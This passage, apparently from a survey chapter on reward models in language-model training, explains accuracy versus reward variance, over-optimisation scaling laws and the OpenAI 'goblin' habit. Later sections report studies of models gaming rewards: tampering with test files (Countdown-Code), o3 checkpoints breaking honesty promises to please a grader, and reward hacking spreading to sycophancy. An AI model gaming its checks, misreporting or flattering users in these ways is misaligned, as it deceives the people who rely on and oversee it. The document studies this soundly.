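Later experiments show that reward models with different benchmark scores can produce language models that perform about equally well. In *RewardBench 2*, eight reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, while the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

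Reward model accuracy can predict policy performance much better when the benchmark is closer to the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained on 17 different reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. A low correlation on a general benchmark may therefore mean that accuracy was measured on the wrong requests, not that it is useless.

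Larger reward models also help more on some tasks than on others. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained the same policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark, even after a correction for style, and about 3% higher accuracy on competition maths than the smallest, but results on code differed by less than 1%. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), training with a reward model of 32 billion parameters gave better results on maths and code than training with one of 9 billion, but clearly worse results on AlignBench, a test of general assistance. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model fitted noise in the comparisons. The two papers' results differ on both chat and code, so size alone is a poor guide to which tasks will benefit.

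### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas policy training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the distances by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which is large when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

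If a policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often, and can adjust each answer's probability separately, the log odds of the good answer start rising at a rate of $g/2$, where $g$ is the reward gap between the two answers. Reducing the gap from 1 to 0.01 cuts the reward variance from 0.25 to 0.000025 and makes learning 100 times slower, even though the reward model ranks the answers perfectly in both cases.

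Multiplying every score by 100 would solve this toy problem, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can give similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, because most of its range covers answers the policy hardly ever writes. For example, it might score gibberish far below everything else.

They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance, averaged over the training prompts, raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting this average to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to produce an improvement that a very inaccurate one produces quickly.

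In a practical test, the researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and trained new reward models to imitate its preferences. Some were trained on comparisons between the policy's own answers, some on comparisons between other models' answers, and the rest on a mixture. The researchers also made a compressed copy of the true reward, which kept the same rankings but had smaller gaps between scores.

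| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly when trained on the compressed true reward than when trained on less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This advantage faded with longer training, because policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

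After one pass, the correlation between variance and true improvement was 0.83, and it rose to 0.94 when variance and accuracy were averaged. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with true improvement. These figures come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but uninformative, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it.

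The best reward model also changed with the starting policy, because different policies write different answers. A single reward model can likewise work better for some tasks than others. If it gives widely varying scores to the policy's short stories but nearly equal scores to its legal advice, the policy will improve quickly at stories and slowly at legal advice, even if the reward model ranks both correctly.

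Some errors can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from the push that training gives to an answer. If the answers are unrelated to one another, this push is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A common answer with a mediocre reward can therefore get a bigger push than an excellent answer that the policy rarely writes.

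Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time (true reward 1), a mediocre one 30% of the time (reward 0.5) and worthless ones otherwise (reward 0). The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes the policy towards each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average. This push is $0.30 \times 0.34 = 0.102$ for the mediocre answer and $0.01 \times 0.84 = 0.0084$ for the excellent one, so the policy drifts towards the mediocre answer. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0. The average falls to 0.01, the push for the excellent answer rises slightly to 0.0099, and the push for the mediocre answer becomes −0.003. This reward model would score lower on an accuracy benchmark because it fails to rank the mediocre answer above the worthless ones, but it steers the policy away from settling for mediocre answers.

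The same problem can affect verifiable rewards. Partial credit for half-right solutions can hold back a policy that produces them much more often than correct ones.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. Across 13 reward models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but some correlations were still weak.

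### A small error can cost a lot

A reward model's accuracy on a dataset depends little on how it scores answers that are rare in that dataset. A reward model with almost no average error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than the best possible policy.

Suppose about half of a language model's answers to one kind of question are good (true reward 1), about half are poor (true reward 0), and one in a thousand cites an invented source (true reward −2). The reward model scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives those with an invented source a 3. In random pairs of these answers, it ranks only about 0.2% of the pairs wrongly. Its average error per answer is $0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$.

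The formula for the optimal policy describes the result of training with this reward model. A lower $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty.

| Policy | Answers with an invented source | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.1% | 0.70 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 8.8% | 0.63 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 97.8% | −1.93 |

The same reward model can improve the policy or ruin it, depending on how hard the developer trains the policy against it. Either way, the reward model would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark drawn from the starting model's answers.

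More data would help here, since 10,000 such comparisons would include about 20 with an invented source. But a reward model used for every kind of request has to detect many rare faults, and some will be too rare for any dataset to cover well.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a reward model's measured error can shrink with more data while the policy that maximises its reward remains poor. The reward in their setting is a weighted sum of known features, and Bradley–Terry fitting recovers the weights as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. However, the theorem measures the remaining error by how much the features varied between the compared answers, so an error in a feature that the comparisons hardly tested counts for very little. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which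 a policy that always picks the answer with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

Their remedy, pessimism, is to score each answer by the low end of its plausible range. Suppose the few relevant comparisons show only that an answer with an invented source scores between −3 and 3, while a good answer scores between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy should choose the good answer, because 0.9 is higher than −3. In the four-answer problem, regret then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends a related guarantee to new prompts if the training prompts cover them well, a condition much like the one in Li and colleagues' theorem.

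A large neural network doesn't come with reliable ranges for its scores, so Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, and they see the KL penalty as one of them. But the same $\beta$ usually applies to every prompt, so a penalty strong enough to protect the policy from the reward model's errors also limits how much the policy improves where the reward model is right. In the example, the policy at $\beta = 1$ mostly avoids the invented sources, but it still writes a poor answer 27% of the time, even though the reward model can tell good answers from poor ones without error.

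## When the language model learns what the reward model likes

In the example of the invented sources, weakening the KL penalty first improved the policy and then ruined it. Measuring this kind of over-optimisation with people is expensive, because they would have to judge answers at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people.

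### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They used PPO without a KL penalty in some runs and best-of-$n$ in others. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

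Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

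Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy began with better answers and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, and didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

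Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance. An answer with a score of 2 then has a true reward of 1 on average, and an answer with a score of 4 has a true reward of 2. High scores overstate the true reward, but choosing answers with higher scores still increases it on average. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to be wrong more systematically about answers unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that uses length as a shortcut for quality, and keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

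Their prompts were the InstructGPT mixture, so each curve averages over many kinds of task and can hide differences between them. Suppose two tasks both have $\alpha = 1$, but $\beta$ is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second. In best-of-$n$ the distance depends only on $n$, so it is the same for both.

| Answers to choose from | True gain, first task | True gain, second task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
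| 43 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

A developer who tuned $n$ on the first task would choose about 1,400 and wipe out the whole gain on the second.

Fresh comparisons should help, as they did in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final true reward. They didn't test this, and they treated the gold model as always right, so their experiments leave out cases where labelers prefer an answer that only looks right.

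### What later work added

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

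Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model, that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the logarithm is about 8.7. Moving further than that from the starting policy can't raise the bound, and doubling the comparisons raises it by only about 4%.

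In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about as well. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, instead of training a policy.

The constant $p$ roughly measures how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. It has little effect on the bound in this example, which falls by only 14% when $p$ is cut to a tenth. But the proof assumes that an answer has the same true reward whatever the prompt, so it doesn't cover cases like the stories and summaries, where the prompt determines whether length is good or bad.

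The curve's shape also depends on where the errors are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares simulated rewards that rank either the best or the worst answers in reverse order. With errors among the best answers, the policy looks acceptable near its starting point, then collapses as it moves away. A reward that ranks the best answers correctly is enough to guide training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that, depending on the errors, the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, instead of rising and then falling.

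### A habit that pays on every task

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called reward models for language models "just a vibe check" because they score what raters tend to like rather than whether an answer solves the problem. He added that the language models trained on these scores soon learn to game them. His description still fits tasks that have no verifiable reward.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an example of this on one task, legal reasoning. During training, the reward rose, and the answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal phrasing. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

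When one reward covers many tasks, a habit that raises the reward on all of them has an advantage over a skill that helps on only one. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally, and the reward model overrates confident wording by 0.1 on every task. Each task also has its own skill, such as checking a drug dose, which adds 0.5 to the reward on that task and nothing elsewhere. Confident wording then raises the meta-objective by 0.1, while checking the dose raises it by $0.5/100 = 0.005$. The policy can learn both in the end, but the training signal for confident wording is 20 times stronger. Good general habits, such as reading the instructions carefully, have the same advantage, which is a large part of why a shared reward works.

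A habit can even spread to requests where it wasn't rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the creatures became more common without the prompt too, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers also went into later training data, which gave the habit a second way to spread. (Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had multiplied as well, but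 most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI's coding product needed an instruction to limit mentions of goblins. The evidence comes from an investigation after the fact, without a controlled rerun. Still, the habit spread beyond the one personality whose reward was faulty. A reward model used for every request could produce habits this widespread even if the policy transferred nothing from one kind of request to another.

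### Two strategies with the same score

Two quite different strategies can earn the same reward throughout training, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose the reward model has learned that answers with citations are better, which is true for most factual questions. On those questions, a policy that tries to give people what they asked for and one that tries to write whatever the reward model scores highly can both include citations and earn the same reward.

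| Request | Serve the request | Write for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a tax rule | With citations, reward 2.0 | With citations, reward 2.0 |
| Compare two medicines | With citations, reward 2.0 | With citations, reward 2.0 |
| Write a letter of condolence | Plain letter, reward 1.0 | Letter with citations, reward 1.5 |

If training contains only the first two kinds of request, both policies write the same answers and get the same scores, so the reward doesn't favour either. Their answers differ when someone asks for the letter. Adding requests for letters to the training prompts would make the reward favour the wrong strategy. More varied prompts help only where the reward model judges the answers correctly, and even there a policy that writes to get a high score, and predicts the score well, does as well as an honest one.

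In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built a model with the second strategy. They taught a language model about supposed biases of reward models, trained it to exploit some of them, and tested it on others held out of that training. A model that had only learned separately rewarded habits would not exploit the held-out biases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models taught in this way generalised and behaved as the described preferences would suggest. Because Marks and colleagues planted the objective deliberately, their experiment shows that a model can have such a strategy, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

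Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, adapted the idea to models in which nobody had planted the objective. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. One copy's documents said that the grader (the automatic process that scores answers in training) preferred one coding style and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Because the preferences conflict, the copies' behaviour shows which one the model follows. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared its preference.

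The researchers tested the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model was trained to please.

They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different points in training. These came from a training run focused on capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

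| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers as training progressed, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

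The grader in these documents graded code automatically, and the results cover only coding tasks. They don't show that a reward model trained on votes has the same effect in conversation. The documents may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't notice.

### Does exploiting one reward lead to exploiting others?

Several experiments suggest that a policy has often learned something more general than a set of separate tricks, so closing one loophole may not remove what it has learned.

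In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could solve or pass by tampering with the files that defined the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning to pass the test, only two learned to cheat. The researchers also trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, before starting reinforcement learning. Several models that had not learned to cheat before now did, and one cheated in 96% of its final tests.

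The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor judged to be cheating rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The models also cheated in a different way from the one they had learned on the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. However, both settings involved code and tests, and the researchers leave open whether the tendency spreads beyond code.

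*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports wider transfer between tasks. Training a model to exploit coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the exploitation of coding rewards from 4.2% to 28.3%. These results are closer to the concern about a shared reward, but the model's role was to find exploits, so the figures may overstate how much transfer happens by accident.

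A model can know how to exploit a reward without being inclined to do it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples of exploits found about 35% of the exploits in 13 new categories when asked to look for them. Without the request, one model still exploited about 25% of cases and the other fewer than 5%. A developer who tested only one of these conditions would misjudge at least one of the models.

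A model can also retain information about a reward's flaws after it stops exploiting them. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on a flawed test until it exploited the flaws in about 40% of cases. When they closed some of the loopholes, training moved the model towards whichever one was still rewarded. Switching to a correct reward cut exploitation to 3%, but the model could still describe the flaws when asked. When they brought back the flawed test, frequent exploitation returned in 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

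These experiments mostly used flawed programs as the reward. Learned judges have exploitable gaps too, as the empty assurances in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment showed.

### Is reward the model's goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a model on reward doesn't necessarily give it the goal of getting reward. In policy training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Training strengthens computations about reward only if they were already helping to produce the behaviour.

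One objection is that training selects policies for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things.

Turner notes, though, that training on many tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while each task's own skills are strengthened only by that task. In the example with 100 tasks, the habit of asking "what would score well here?" helps on all of them. *Physics of RL* makes the same argument, on the condition that what the policy learns about reward on one task carries over to the others. Turner's essay also leaves aside the effect of starting from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already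 been trained on text about reward models and graders, so it doesn't have to invent the idea before further training can strengthen it.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern took the other side, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. RL² offers some support, since an ordinary algorithm trains a policy that then adapts to get more reward. To seek reward in one-step RLHF, a policy would have to rely on beliefs about what the reward model favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes a middle position. It argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal, but that the same assumptions make several similar goals plausible too.

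High scores in training can't settle this, since *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that all the rival motives would earn them. The motives do predict different behaviour once the reward and the task come apart. In the citation example, they would look like this:

| Test | Serves the request | Has a habit of citing | Pursues the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the scorer now dislikes citations | Cites where it helps | Keeps citing | Stops citing |
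| It reads that the scorer likes rhymes, which training never rewarded | Rhymes only if asked | Doesn't rhyme | Starts to rhyme |
| It can finish the task for no reward, or be rewarded without finishing | Finishes the task | Follows the habit | Takes the reward |

The last row is Turner's own criterion for what the essay calls a reward optimizer. Ordinary cheating on a test doesn't meet it, because an honest solution would usually have earned the reward too. A policy that cheats may simply have found the easier way to earn it.

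On this reading the goblins look like a habit, since they appeared where no reward for them applied. The o3 results look more like pursuit of the score. When the documents said the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, the late checkpoint kept its promise, leaving the task undone, 91% of the time. That comes close to Turner's test, but Højmark and colleagues measure only whether beliefs about the grader change behaviour. Their method doesn't distinguish a model that pleases the grader as an end in itself from one that does so to protect some other aim, such as avoiding further modification.

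They also treat reward-seeking as varying with the setting, so a model might do what the grader rewards in coding tasks but not in conversation. To run the matching experiment for a reward model trained on votes, researchers could tell one copy of a chat model that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with citations but users don't like them, tell another copy the reverse, and compare the letters of condolence that the two copies write.
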